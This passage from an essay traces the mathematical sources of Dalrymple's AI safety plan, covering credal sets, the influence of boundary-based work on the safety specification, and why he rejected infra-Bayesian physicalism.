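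The same footnote compares credal sets with MIRI's 2013 scheme, where Dalrymple says convex sets of probability distributions are "also the central concept". This is right about the mathematics, since the existence proof depends on each guess having a convex set of possible answers. But the 2013 scheme uses the sets only to prove that suitable probabilities exist, and its reasoner ends up with a single probability for every sentence. Dalrymple wants to keep the whole set, because it represents what the engineers don't know about the world, and to check the policy against its worst member. He introduces the comparison with "Incidentally" and doesn't suggest that he took the idea from the 2013 paper, so the footnote isn't evidence that the paper influenced him.

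Garrabrant and Andrew Critch, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", influenced the plan more directly through other work. Dalrymple was optimistic that people could write an adequate safety specification, largely because the two had recently made progress in defining boundaries mathematically. According to Kolly and Segerie, he wanted to express most of the harms to avoid as violations of such boundaries.

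Dalrymple also considered infra-Bayesian physicalism, a part of Kosoy's research that is much closer to agent foundations, but decided against using it. The theory describes agents that are part of the world they reason about. The 2024 paper cites Kosoy's post on it, but only for its treatment of nondeterminism. In 2022 Dalrymple called this direction philosophically promising and thought that the most ambitious kinds of alignment would probably need something like it. He planned a temporary system to prevent a catastrophe while others worked out the philosophy. For this he preferred a fixed line between the system and the world, which is probably easier to compute. He also expected physicalist policies to fail cautious safety requirements, because they would take account of their own situation and pursue consequences without a limited scope.
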